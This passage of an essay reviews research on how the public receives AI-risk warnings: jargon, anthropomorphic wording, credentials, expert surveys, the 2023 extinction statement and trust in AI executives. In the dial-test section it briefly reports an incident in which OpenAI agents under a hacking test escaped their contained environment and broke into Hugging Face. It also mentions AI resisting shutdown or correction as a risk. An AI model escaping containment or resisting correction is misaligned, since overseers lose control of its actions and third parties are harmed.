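### Jargon and the general public

Most people would find a machine-learning paper as hard to follow as a LessWrong post. Psychologists have tested how lay readers react to technical vocabulary, mostly with texts about other sciences, and can vary the wording much more precisely than Gates and Burns did.

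Jargon can make a bad explanation seem better. *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (Cruz and Lombrozo, 2025) reports nine experiments. In the first three, about 2,200 people rated explanations of scientific facts, such as why some sweets give off sparks of light when crushed. Some explanations were circular, such as "Because candy is crushed, this can result in visible light." Others were minimal, and others gave every step between cause and effect. Cruz and Lombrozo either added jargon, such as "charged leptons", or replaced ordinary words with it. The table shows by how many points the jargon raised or lowered the average rating. An asterisk marks changes too small to distinguish from chance.

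| Explanation | Satisfaction: jargon added | Satisfaction: jargon replaces plain words | Comprehensibility: jargon added | Comprehensibility: jargon replaces plain words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | +0.68 | +0.40 | −0.10* | −0.48 |
| Minimal | −0.02* | −0.31 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Complete | −0.08* | −0.39 | −0.55 | −0.83 |

These ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.6 to 1.9 points, so the largest gain is a bit over a third of a standard deviation. Without jargon, circular explanations averaged 2.81 for satisfaction and complete ones averaged 4.40. Adding jargon that explained nothing to a circular explanation raised satisfaction by about two-fifths of that difference.

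Cruz and Lombrozo think readers notice the gap in a circular explanation and assume that the technical term fills it. Invented words had the same effect. For example, readers were more satisfied with an explanation of food waste when it contained "dryholysis". The advantage of jargon roughly halved when people first had to write their own explanation. Lombrozo calls the effect an illusion of understanding, according to Horizons' *Specialist jargon hides trivialities* (2025), but Cruz and Lombrozo's paper adds that readers need not be irrational. A reader may correctly take an unfamiliar word as a sign that somebody else understands the matter.

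Short warnings about AI are often circular in this way. In "The system might pursue the wrong goals because it is misaligned", the reason repeats the claim, since a misaligned system is one whose goals are wrong. "It will resist being switched off because of instrumental convergence" explains no more to a reader who doesn't know the term. If the results carry over to AI, which these experiments didn't test, both sentences would satisfy readers more than they should. A writer who explains why staying switched on is useful for almost any goal doesn't need the term, and adding it would lose some readers.

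Jargon can also put people off. In *Jargon as a barrier to effective science communication*, Bullock, Colón Amill and colleagues (2019) had 650 Americans read short paragraphs about self-driving cars, surgical robots and the 3D printing of living tissue. Some readers got ten technical terms per paragraph and others got plain equivalents. On a seven-point scale of how easy the text was to process, the jargon group averaged 4.57 and the plain group 5.27, a gap of about 0.7 standard deviations. Definitions that appeared when readers pointed at a term did not reduce the gap, though readers had to choose to look at them.

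People who found the text harder also resisted it more, considered the technologies riskier and supported them less. Bullock and colleagues estimate that, by making the text harder, jargon raised resistance by 0.21 points and perceived risk by 0.11, or about a fifth and a tenth of a standard deviation. They measured difficulty, resistance and risk in the same session, so they cannot be sure which caused which. Their paragraphs introduced new technologies, and readers who resisted the text trusted the technology less. A reader who resists a warning has a reason to trust the technology more, so these results don't show that jargon helps a warning by making AI sound dangerous.

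*The Effects of Jargon on Processing Fluency, Self-Perceptions, and Scientific Engagement* adds that jargon weakened readers' sense of belonging to the science community, and with it their interest. This evidence is probably not independent of Ohio State University's *The use of jargon kills people's interest in science, politics*, which describes the same number of participants and the same three technologies.

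Readers also judge an author by vocabulary, which affects perceived competence and honesty differently. In Cruz and Lombrozo's work, jargon made the source seem more expert, whether the explanation was circular or complete. Plain language has tended to make authors seem more honest. *Jargon avoidance in the public communication of science*, based on an online survey of 1,192 people, reports that an author who avoided jargon seemed to have more integrity and goodwill. The researchers had expected easy texts to have some drawbacks but did not find them.

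In *From complexity to clarity*, Markowitz (2024) compared summaries that scientists had written for general readers in *PNAS* with simpler ones that GPT-4 wrote from the same papers' abstracts. The 274 participants rated the scientist behind the simpler version as more trustworthy (4.70 against 4.42 out of 7) and more credible (4.72 against 4.47), but less intelligent (5.00 against 5.15). When he repeated the test with 250 new people and four times as many papers, the loss in perceived intelligence was about the same, but the gains in trust and credibility shrank to less than 0.1 points and were no longer statistically significant. Readers of the simpler versions did write more accurate summaries of the research. GPT-4 may have changed the content as well as the wording, so these results may not be due to wording alone.

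An AI researcher who writes plainly for the public might therefore seem slightly less clever and slightly more honest, by a few tenths of a point at most. The evidence that plain writing helps readers understand is stronger than the evidence for either of these effects.

It is unclear how far this applies to community terms, because none of these experiments used one in a warning. Surveys that ask people to rate the labels "effective altruism" and "longtermism" don't resolve this, because they test names for movements, not warnings. People probably respond to "mesa-optimizer" as they would to any other unfamiliar technical word. "P(doom)" is less typical, because it combines mathematical notation with an everyday word that most people associate with films and prophecy. Someone who has never seen it may think they understand it, and may react more to "doom" than to the probability.

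### Describing AI as if it were human

People say that a chatbot "thinks", "decides" or "hallucinates", and critics argue that these everyday words make the public overestimate what AI can do. Warnings about AI risk often use such words, because it is hard to describe a loss of human control without saying that a machine "wants" something.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether describing AI in human-like language changes people's opinions of it. They recruited Americans online and gave each seven or eight pages of articles, either about language models (the technology behind chatbots) or about the systems that recommend films and products. They edited each set of articles into a version with human-like language and a version without it, keeping the substance the same. The human-like version said that nobody fully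 understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other said that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants answered questions about who is responsible when AI does harm, whether humans might lose control of it, whether it will replace workers, how well safety tests work, and whether it is good for society.

Hou and colleagues analysed the answers with Bayes factors, which are likelihood ratios like the one for warnings above. Here, the ratio measures how many times more probable the results are if the wording matters than if it doesn't, or the reverse. Among the 718 people who read these articles and passed a comprehension test, the results favoured no effect on twelve of thirteen measures, including loss of human control, and were inconclusive on the other.

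Another 97 people read what the researchers called the "Doomsday" packet, three articles about catastrophic risks and other serious harms from AI. One passage compared the future power of AI to that of nuclear weapons. Afterward, these readers had a more negative view of AI's effect on society (Bayes factor of about 147,000 to one) and less confidence in safety testing (about 37 to one). It was unclear whether their views on humans losing control of AI had changed. Their views on jobs changed little or not at all.

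Hou and colleagues conclude that people may respond more to a text's content than to its style. The results point that way, but the evidence on human-like wording is stronger than the evidence on the Doomsday articles. To test the wording, they randomly assigned readers to different versions. For the Doomsday articles, they compared each reader's answers before and after reading, but they used different questions about safety testing each time, always in the same order. Some of the fall in confidence may therefore come from the change in questions. The result on AI's effect on society is more secure because that question was the same both times. The Doomsday articles also differed from the others in argument, tone, author and topic, so the study can't show which of these moved readers.

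The result for wording has limits too. Hou and colleagues excluded people who answered fewer than seven of nine comprehension questions correctly, but according to Petty and Cacioppo's theory, inattentive readers are the most likely to be swayed by surface features. A single session also cannot show how years of reading about machines that "think" might affect people. Still, telling the public that an AI "wants" something probably does little to change their opinion of AI on that occasion.

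### How AIDS activists learned the language of medicine

Outsiders can learn an expert language thoroughly instead of borrowing a few words from it. Sociologist Steven Epstein's *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (1995) describes American AIDS activists in the late 1980s and early 1990s who wanted faster access to experimental drugs and a say in how doctors tested them. Few had scientific training, but members of the New York group ACT UP taught themselves virology, immunology and the statistics of drug trials, with help from a chemist in the group and from sympathetic doctors. Mark Harrington, a former scriptwriter, began by compiling a glossary of the words he would need.

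Once AIDS activists knew the vocabulary, they could read trial plans and object to particular rules. Researchers often barred participants from taking other medicines, to measure one drug's effect cleanly. The activists replied that dying patients would secretly take other medicines anyway and spoil the data, and that doctors needed to know how a drug worked in ordinary patients. Within a few years, the activists had seats on the committees of the government's main network for AIDS drug trials.

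The activists gained standing with AIDS researchers and government health officials. Epstein attributes this only partly to their vocabulary. They could also claim to speak for patients, whose cooperation the researchers needed. They linked moral arguments to arguments about method, and they took sides in disputes that already divided the experts, since some statisticians had long favoured less restrictive trials. They also organised large protests. No comparison group protested equally hard without learning the science, so we cannot tell from this case how much the language contributed.

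People who warn about AI have tried something similar, as MIRI did when it began describing its worries in machine-learning terms, but their position is weaker. AI companies do not depend on their cooperation the way a drug trial depends on patients. A prediction about losing control of AI before 2100 also may not prove right or wrong within a few years, as an activist's claim about a trial could.

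AIDS activists lost some of their standing in their own movement by learning the scientists' language. Those who had mastered the science were mostly white, well-educated gay men, and other members found it hard to follow, let alone check, what they were negotiating. Some women in ACT UP called for a pause in meetings with government officials, and in 1992 leading treatment activists broke away to form the Treatment Action Group. Several of the self-taught experts had also moved closer to the researchers' view of what counts as good evidence. In *Impure Science* (1996), Epstein recounts how the Treatment Action Group opposed the accelerated approval of a new AIDS drug in 1994 and asked for a larger trial first, which angered activists who were still making the movement's original demands.

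## Scientific credentials

AIDS activists had to work for a hearing that a professor of medicine could take for granted. Like the professor, computer scientists who warn about AI have academic standing. But Americans rate AI scientists less favourably than other scientists, and it is unclear whether that makes their warnings less believable.

### How Americans rate AI scientists

Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, compared what American adults think of AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. They used a nationally representative panel. The ratings of climate scientists date from November 2023, when they surveyed 1,538 people, and those of the other two groups from February 2024 (1,555 people) and February 2025 (1,716). Respondents said how far they agreed with thirteen statements, which fall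 under five factors:

- credibility: whether the scientists are competent and trustworthy and share the respondent's values
- prudence: for example, whether their work creates unintended consequences and replaces old problems with new ones
- lack of bias: whether they overcome human and political biases and reach unbiased conclusions
- self-correction: whether they catch mistakes, take responsibility for them and prevent fraud
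- benefit: whether their findings help the country and people like the respondent.

AI scientists scored significantly lower overall than the other two groups, and their score did not change significantly between 2024 and 2025. The next table gives percentages from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Annenberg survey finds public perception of scientists' credibility slips* (2024), which covers the surveys of late 2023 and early 2024. Each figure is the share of respondents who agreed, except in the last row, which shows the share who had "a great deal" or "a lot" of trust.

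| Statement | Scientists in general | Climate scientists | AI scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| They are competent | 70% | 62% | 49% |
| They are trustworthy | 59% | 54% | 28% |
| They share my values | 36% | 38% | 15% |
| Their findings benefit the country | 66% | 50% | 41% |
| Their findings benefit people like me | 60% | 44% | 35% |
| I trust them to act in the best interest of people like me | 36% | 39% | 12% |

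Americans seem to doubt AI scientists' trustworthiness more than their competence. In 2025, on a scale from 1 to 5, they rated AI scientists 0.26 points lower than scientists in general for competence and 0.59 points lower for trustworthiness. Only 15 per cent agreed that AI scientists share their values, but this partly reflects indecision, since 35 per cent disagreed and half did neither. The average rating for trustworthiness was 2.97, close to the middle of the scale.

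AI scientists got their worst rating for unintended consequences. In 2024, 59 per cent of respondents agreed that AI scientists create unintended consequences, and 9 per cent disagreed. Walter and colleagues say that this item drives the difference between AI and the other fields. Their averages only partly support that, because in 2025 the gap between AI scientists and scientists in general was 0.52 points for unintended consequences but slightly larger for trustworthiness and for personal benefit (0.54).

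Someone who thinks AI scientists create unintended consequences already accepts part of a warning about AI. If she also suspects them of overselling their work, she would discount their reassurances but has reason to take notice when one calls that work dangerous, since she would expect them to say so only if they meant it. If she instead thinks they are incompetent or will say anything for attention, she should discount their warnings too. The Annenberg surveys can't show which attitude is more common, because respondents rated a profession without reading a message from any of its members.

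The surveys also compare AI scientists only with other scientists. But a professor who warns about AI competes for attention with bloggers, campaigners and company executives, some of whom the public may trust even less. We don't know whom respondents had in mind when the 2024 survey asked about "scientists studying AI". It could have been Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who now warns about it, or an engineer at a company that sells chatbots.

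AI scientists have one clear advantage over climate scientists, which is that opinion of them is less divided by politics. In 2025 liberals rated them only 0.28 points higher than conservatives did, compared with 0.85 points for scientists in general and 1.32 for climate scientists in 2023. Walter concluded that AI has not become a partisan subject in the United States, "at least not yet" (Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General*). The ratings also seem to matter less for policy. Together with ideology, they accounted for about 20 per cent of the variation in support for federal funding of AI research in 2025, compared with 46 per cent for science in general and 61 per cent for climate science. However, the surveys did not ask about restricting research, and the funding results may not apply to it.

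### The 2023 statement on extinction

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published the best-known attempt to use scientific standing to warn the public about AI. The one-sentence statement says that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other large dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. It contains no argument, evidence or probability, so apart from the comparison with familiar dangers, readers had little to go on except the names of the people who signed it.

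More than 350 people signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, according to Roose's *New York Times* report *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (2023). They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks. LeCun, who then led AI research at Meta, did not sign, according to IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they're ushering in risk of extinction* (2023). The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also mentions philosophers, legal scholars, economists, physicists and pandemic specialists among the signatories.

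Because the list of signatories was so mixed, everyone who reported the statement could choose whom to present as the speaker. The press release announced a warning by "Top AI Scientists", Roose's headline attributed it to industry leaders, and IT Brew's to chief executives. The Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) raised the question of whether the warning was a marketing ploy, a more natural suspicion about companies than about a retired professor. Readers of different reports therefore saw the same sentence attributed to different people, so we can't tell from the public reaction what the scientists' names contributed.

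*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) considers the statement the most successful effort to get public and media attention for existential risk from AI, but finds little strong evidence that such warnings increased public interest. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation close to effective altruism, found that 59 per cent of Americans agreed with the statement and 26 per cent disagreed. In a YouGov poll of 1,001 American voters that July, 70 per cent agreed. Only about 40 per cent of 273 Harvard undergraduates surveyed in 2024 did.

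Rethink Priorities then asked 1,101 other Americans on the survey platform Prolific to explain their answers, and sorted the comments of the 342 who disagreed. A comment could count under more than one heading:

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 22% |
| Humans will stay in control of it | 9% |
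| AI has benefits | 9% |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 3% |

The most common objection, that other problems matter more, is partly a response to the wording. The statement lists AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, which encourages readers to compare them, and a person can believe that AI might cause extinction and still think nuclear war is more urgent. Many respondents named climate change, which the statement leaves out. Younger people were more likely than older ones to say that other problems matter more (43 per cent against 28 per cent). Researchers long avoided the subject partly because it sounded like science fiction, but only about ten of these 342 people raised that objection.

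The signatories' qualifications do not appear among the reasons. This is only weak evidence that the qualifications made no difference, because the question was about the sentence rather than its signatories, and people often don't know why they believe something. A better test would show the sentence to one group with the scientists' names, to another with the executives' names, and to a third with no names.

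### Experiments on credentials and expert agreement

No published experiment appears to have varied only the speaker's scientific credentials in a text about catastrophic AI risk. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) is the closest, but it is about AI and electricity. The experiment randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to five groups. One group read nothing. The other four read either that AI could cut energy use in buildings or that its own consumption could rival that of entire countries, with the claim attributed to either scientific research or a news article.

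Participants then rated how good or bad they expected AI's effect on the environment to be, on a scale from −100 to 100. The negative text lowered their ratings by 28.4 points when it cited a scientist and by 30.4 when it cited the news. The positive text raised them by 20.4 and 20.7 points, respectively. The source made a detectable difference to only one outcome, a preference for AI-enabled fridges, and with so many outcomes compared, that could easily be chance.

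These readers evidently responded to what the text said and hardly at all to who said it. But the sources differed little. The scientist was presented without a name, university or prize, and the news articles reported scientists' findings, so everyone was reading science at first or second hand. The groups were sized to detect a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation, so the study could have missed a smaller one. The result may also depend on the subject. Engineers can measure how much electricity a data centre uses, but readers of a warning that people may lose control of AI have to trust a forecast.

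Informal polling comes closer to testing whether it helps to say that experts agree. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four small polls by a research group that also surveys AI scientists. The pollsters asked people how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, showed them one of eleven arguments, and asked again. In the main round, with 500 people, the real arguments raised the average estimate by about 1.3 points. The argument from expert opinion did worst, behind even a dummy argument that AI might contribute a lot to music production.

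I would not make much of the ranking. If the pollsters divided the 500 evenly, about 45 people saw each argument, and since 65 per cent of participants did not change their answer, each place in the ranking depends on the roughly 16 who did. Still, there is a good reason why the argument might backfire. It told participants that experts give extinction a substantial probability, such as 5 per cent, but the median participant had started at 11 per cent. Someone who starts there and trusts the experts ought to lower her estimate, and a commenter on the post suspected that people had done this. The same figure would alarm a person who had thought the danger negligible.

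Other comparisons of experts and the public have had similar results. The 119 academic AI experts in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) saw less risk and more usefulness in AI than 1,100 members of the public did. A truthful report of what the average AI expert thinks might therefore make the public less worried.

Climate researchers have run much larger experiments on expert agreement. Van der Linden and colleagues (2015) called the belief that scientists agree a "gateway belief" because, among 1,104 Americans, increases in it accompanied small increases in belief in climate change, worry and support for action. Večkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on 10,527 people in 27 countries. Telling people that 97 per cent of climate scientists accept human-caused climate change raised their estimates of the agreement by nearly half a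 standard deviation. It raised their own belief in climate change and their worry by less than a tenth of a standard deviation, and had no detectable direct effect on support for public action. Belief may have changed little because most participants already believed in climate change.

AI has no equivalent of the 97 per cent figure, which is the share of scientists who accept a claim. The best-known number for AI is a probability estimate from AI Impacts' 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Half of those who answered one version of the question put the chance of extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" at 5 per cent or more. The mean was 16.2 per cent, far above the median because a minority gave very high answers. Half of respondents seeing at least a 5 per cent chance is a much weaker kind of agreement than nearly all scientists accepting a claim.

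Some researchers reject even the 5 per cent. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of the questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective and that he had declined to answer them. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey team reply that 95 per cent of the people who answered any question reached the end. They calculate that the median would still be 5 per cent even if everyone who dropped out had been among the least worried. This calculation doesn't account for people who, like Dietterich, never started. Roughly one in seven of the about 20,000 researchers invited took part.

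Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports on nearly 4,000 researchers who described their concerns in their own words. Most wrote about how people use AI now, and few wrote about apocalypse. The two surveys are compatible, since a researcher can give extinction a 5 per cent chance and still name misuse as her main worry. But a campaigner could quote one survey and a sceptic the other, and both would report expert opinion accurately.

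### A rationalist at Harvard

People without academic credentials can also gain credibility by speaking at a university. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke at a public book event that Harvard's Division of Science and its library organised with a local bookshop. He and Yudkowsky had written *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes before the audience asked questions.

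Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, report what the audience thought. Before and after the event, people chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. About 180 people came, and 89 answered both times. Their average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. The median moved from the range of 40–60 per cent to that of 60–80. People who knew least about the subject moved most:

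| Previous exposure to the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

(One more person had heard nothing about the arguments before.)

The self-described experts were the only group whose average fell. Kestin and Soares suggest that these experts may have been better able to appreciate some of the counterarguments, but the fall comes from only two of the ten. If changes in either direction were equally likely, both would move down one time in four. The experts were also not necessarily AI researchers. The question was how much they had heard or read about the arguments for existential risk, so a keen reader of LessWrong could count as an expert. The other eight had probably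 heard most of what Soares said, so it is unsurprising that their views stayed the same.

Kestin and Soares express the strength of their results as likelihood ratios. Nine of the people with little exposure raised their estimates and none lowered them. The paper reports this as 512 to one in favour of an upward shift, because a fair coin has a 1 in 512 chance of landing heads nine times in a row. But a coin is a poor baseline for what would have happened without the talk. People who have just heard an hour of discussion about extinction may raise their answers because they think the organisers expect it, even in an anonymous poll. The event had no control group that heard a talk on another subject, or answered twice before hearing Soares, which would have helped to measure this effect.

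The audience had also chosen to attend an event about human extinction. Before Soares spoke, their median estimate was already ten times that of the researchers in AI Impacts' survey, though the two questions differed slightly. Another 40 people answered only the first poll, and if they were less impressed than those who stayed to answer the second, the true rise was smaller. The speaker and the moderator wrote the paper, and both had an interest in the event going well. They acknowledge that the audience was not representative and that respondents may have felt social pressure.

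The event shows that a leading member of the rationalist community can speak under a famous university's name without most of a sympathetic audience becoming more sceptical. It is unknown how much Harvard helped, because newcomers may have responded to Soares's arguments, the setting, the presence of a physicist who took him seriously, or other people in the room. If half the audience had heard the same conversation in a community hall, comparing the two halves would have given evidence about the university's effect.

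### How a novice can choose between experts

Credentials help least when people with equally good ones disagree. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun share a prize for closely related work, but the first two signed the extinction statement and LeCun considers the danger close to nil. The philosopher Alvin Goldman analysed this predicament in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). A novice hears two experts contradict each other and cannot check their claims, because doing so takes the knowledge she lacks. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that she can still use:

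- the arguments each expert gives, and how well each answers the other
- how many other experts agree with each of them
- what people who can judge expertise think of them, including the degrees and prizes they have received
- each expert's interests and biases
- each expert's past record.

Goldman accepts that a novice usually can't assess a technical argument. But if one expert keeps rebutting the other's points and the other has no reply, the novice may take this as a sign of greater expertise. Debating skill can look much the same, and so can having the last word. In AI Impacts' first small poll, each argument for AI risk came with counterarguments underneath. Participants often called the argument fairly compelling, yet 21 of the 40 then lowered their estimates of the risk and 7 raised them. In two later rounds without the counterarguments, estimates rose overall. They also rose at Harvard,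 where Soares could reply to Kestin's objections. So a novice who applies this test should look for exchanges in which both sides had a fair chance to reply.

Experts who only repeat one another should count as one, like the copied warnings in the earlier table. Goldman's example is a guru whose disciples believe whatever he tells them. People can easily suspect a close-knit community of this, but the other side's numbers have a similar weakness. Of the academics in Field's survey, 70 per cent had at most heard of instrumental convergence. Someone who dismisses an argument they have never encountered adds little to the case against it. It would be most useful to count researchers who knew the arguments well and had no previous attachment to either side, but no survey has identified them.

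A Turing Award is the sort of evidence Goldman means by the judgement of others, but it doesn't help a novice choose a side in this dispute. A prize is also evidence of skill at the work that won it. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun won theirs for showing how to make neural networks learn, so a novice can infer that they understand the technology. The award is weaker evidence that they can judge whether governments would notice a dangerous system in time.

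Both sides also have interests that could bias them. AI scientists have careers in the field they would be condemning, and people who work on AI safety depend on donors who think the danger is real.

The remaining evidence is an expert's past record, which Goldman thinks may be the best evidence a novice has. A novice need not understand astronomy to see whether an eclipse happens on the day an astronomer predicted. This test is hard to apply to existential risk, because nobody would be alive to see a prediction of human extinction come true, and someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent expects humanity to survive, as sceptics do. The novice can check only related predictions, such as how fast AI would improve. Kestin and Soares note that AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad more than a decade earlier than forecasters had predicted in 2021. A commenter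 on LessWrong's copy of *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* thinks AI experts have a terrible record, because they mostly dismissed human-level AI and their forecasts shifted by about twenty years with small changes in the question.

These misses are a reason to distrust confident claims that AI will progress slowly, but they are much weaker evidence about whether AI is dangerous. Someone who correctly predicted rapid progress could still be wrong about whether capable systems will resist human control.

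### Which expertise is relevant

AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* includes an argument from expert opinion, which lists AI researchers, forecasters, specialists in AI risk and relevant social scientists among the people best placed to judge. It also includes the objection that most of these groups have not shown that they can forecast well, and that none has shown that it can forecast speculative events more than five years ahead.

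Different specialists also know different things. In Field's survey, safety researchers knew the most about the theory of dangerous AI but slightly less than other respondents about ordinary machine learning. Field found two clusters of opinion. People in one see AI as a tool that its users can control and switch off, and people in the other see future AI as an agent with drives of its own. Safety researchers and academics even disagreed about a technical question that academics might seem better placed to answer, which was whether existing methods can produce AI that does science better than the best human scientists. Safety researchers averaged 3.57 on a five-point scale of agreement and academics 2.40, but the exact averages mean little because the survey included only about ten safety researchers.

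A novice can judge experts' credentials better by splitting the warning into steps and asking who knows about each. For people to lose control of AI permanently, someone must first build a system capable of taking control. Forecasters and machine-learning researchers have relevant expertise on that step. The system must then pursue aims its developers did not intend and resist correction, which researchers who study how training shapes behaviour can help assess. Finally, companies and governments must fail to stop it. Specialists in computer security, economics or politics may know more about that than people who build neural networks.

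Suppose a novice thinks a disaster requires three steps and gives each a 50 per cent chance if the previous ones have happened. Her probability for the disaster is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 per cent. If a respected machine-learning researcher tells her that the second step is 80 per cent likely, and she defers to him completely on that step, her estimate should rise to 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 20 per cent. If he says instead that the whole disaster is 80 per cent likely, she needs to know where he got his figures for the other two steps, because his credentials do not cover them.

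## Employers, funders and suspected self-interest

The chief executive of an AI company can see test results that no outside professor has seen, but also has far more money at stake in what the public believes about AI. The job can therefore make the executive seem both more competent and less honest.

### Whom Americans trust on AI

About three in four Americans distrust the people who run AI companies. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 45 per cent of adults had no trust at all in these leaders and 29 per cent had "not so much". Another 21 per cent had some trust and 3 per cent had a lot.

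In the same poll, 73 per cent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, so at least 47 per cent of respondents must have both distrusted the leaders and been concerned. People evidently don't need to trust AI executives to believe that AI is dangerous, and distrust may be one reason some of them believe it.

Quinnipiac asked about trust in general, so its results don't separate respondents who think AI executives are selfish from those who think they are incompetent. A CNBC poll of 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34 came closer to asking about motive by asking whether named executives could be trusted to act responsibly on AI. Financial Express' *70% young Americans distrust AI’s biggest names* reports that about 76 per cent distrusted Dario Amodei of Anthropic and about 70 per cent distrusted Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company makes the chatbot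 Grok. Microsoft's Satya Nadella was the least distrusted, at 65 per cent. Amodei often warns about AI, but his low score doesn't show that the warnings made people trust him less, since the four men differ in many other ways. Amodei called the public's negative view of AI "fundamentally a crisis of trust" with causes that go back decades, according to Common Dreams' *Opposition to AI Goes Beyond Data Centers* (2026).

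Opinion of technology companies used to be more evenly divided. In a survey published in 2019, the political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 Americans how much confidence they had in various organisations to develop AI in the public's best interests. Each respondent rated five organisations, so between 632 and 674 people rated each organisation in the table. The figures come from the Center for the Governance of AI's *Topline questionnaire*.

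| Organisation | A great deal or a fair amount of confidence | Not too much or none | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| University researchers | 50% | 35% | 15% |
| US military | 49% | 38% | 12% |
| Tech companies | 44% | 43% | 12% |
| A non-profit AI research organisation (e.g., OpenAI) | 40% | 37% | 23% |
| US civilian government | 30% | 57% | 14% |
| Facebook | 19% | 68% | 13% |

The military did almost as well as the universities, although few people probably thought of soldiers as experts on machine learning. Respondents may have been judging whose side an organisation was on. They also distinguished sharply between "tech companies" and Facebook, so a pollster's choice of example can greatly affect the results. Because of this, and because Quinnipiac asked about leaders rather than companies, the gap between 43 per cent in 2019 and 74 per cent in 2026 is only a rough guide to how far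 trust has fallen. Zhang and Dafoe gave OpenAI as an example of a non-profit, but it is now one of the companies whose leaders most Americans distrust.

More recent surveys suggest that people prefer advice from outside the industry. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for strict limits on AI, the sources Americans trusted for guidance on AI safety included AI researchers at universities and non-profits, international bodies and independent technology journalists. One person in five trusted nobody. Independent scientists came first in Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026), and company chiefs ranked low. In a 70-country study by the Collective Intelligence Project, described in CleanTechnica's *Study Suggests People Trust AI More That Government And Social Media*, people trusted only family doctors and public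 research institutions more than AI chatbots, and they did not trust the companies that make the chatbots.

The label "independent scientist" implies both a credential and no financial interest, and none of these surveys tests the two separately. A pollster could do so by asking about two equally qualified researchers, one employed by a university and the other by an AI company. The scientist's advantage may also depend on the respondent's party. University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults and found that Americans are not divided by party over AI itself, but are divided by party over whether they trust scientists to keep the public's interests in mind.

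### Dial tests with and without the executives

Someone who distrusts AI executives might still believe them when they call their own products dangerous. In the summer of 2026, the American research firm Engagious dial-tested such warnings on small groups. In a dial test, participants listen to a script and continuously adjust a dial or on-screen slider to show how favourably they are reacting. Software averages the settings second by second, so researchers can see which sentences people liked and disliked. A moderator then asks the group why.

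Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers two rounds of tests with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. The late July script used warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei as the reason people should worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

For the second round, on 13 and 20 August, Engagious replaced the executives with an account of a July incident in which AI agents built by OpenAI, during a test of their hacking ability, escaped the closed environment meant to contain them and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reported that the new script had "a sizable persuasive effect" and that participants who would earlier have considered the future dangers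 conjecture now found them plausible.

The Engagious tests can't establish that executives are bad messengers for conservatives, because Engagious changed the script's content as well as its sources. The first script relied on the executives' authority to support a forecast, while the second described an event. Conservatives might have been just as unimpressed by a forecast from three professors, and just as alarmed by the Hugging Face story if Altman had told it. Engagious also added an admission that the risks sound like Hollywood science fiction, and replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the more popular claim that it dehumanises them.

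The groups were also small, though Engagious does not report their sizes or the dial scores. If, for example, each round had 25 conservatives and the share convinced rose from 40 to 60 per cent, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in five, even if the scripts were equally persuasive. A proper test would randomly assign several hundred conservatives to one of four scripts, containing the executives' warnings, the incident, both or neither.

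In the first round, participants supported all six regulations that Engagious proposed, such as government testing of AI systems, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The problems above affect this finding less because it doesn't depend on comparing the rounds. It suggests that a messenger may be able to win support for safety tests without convincing people that AI could cause extinction.

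### The argument that company warnings are marketing

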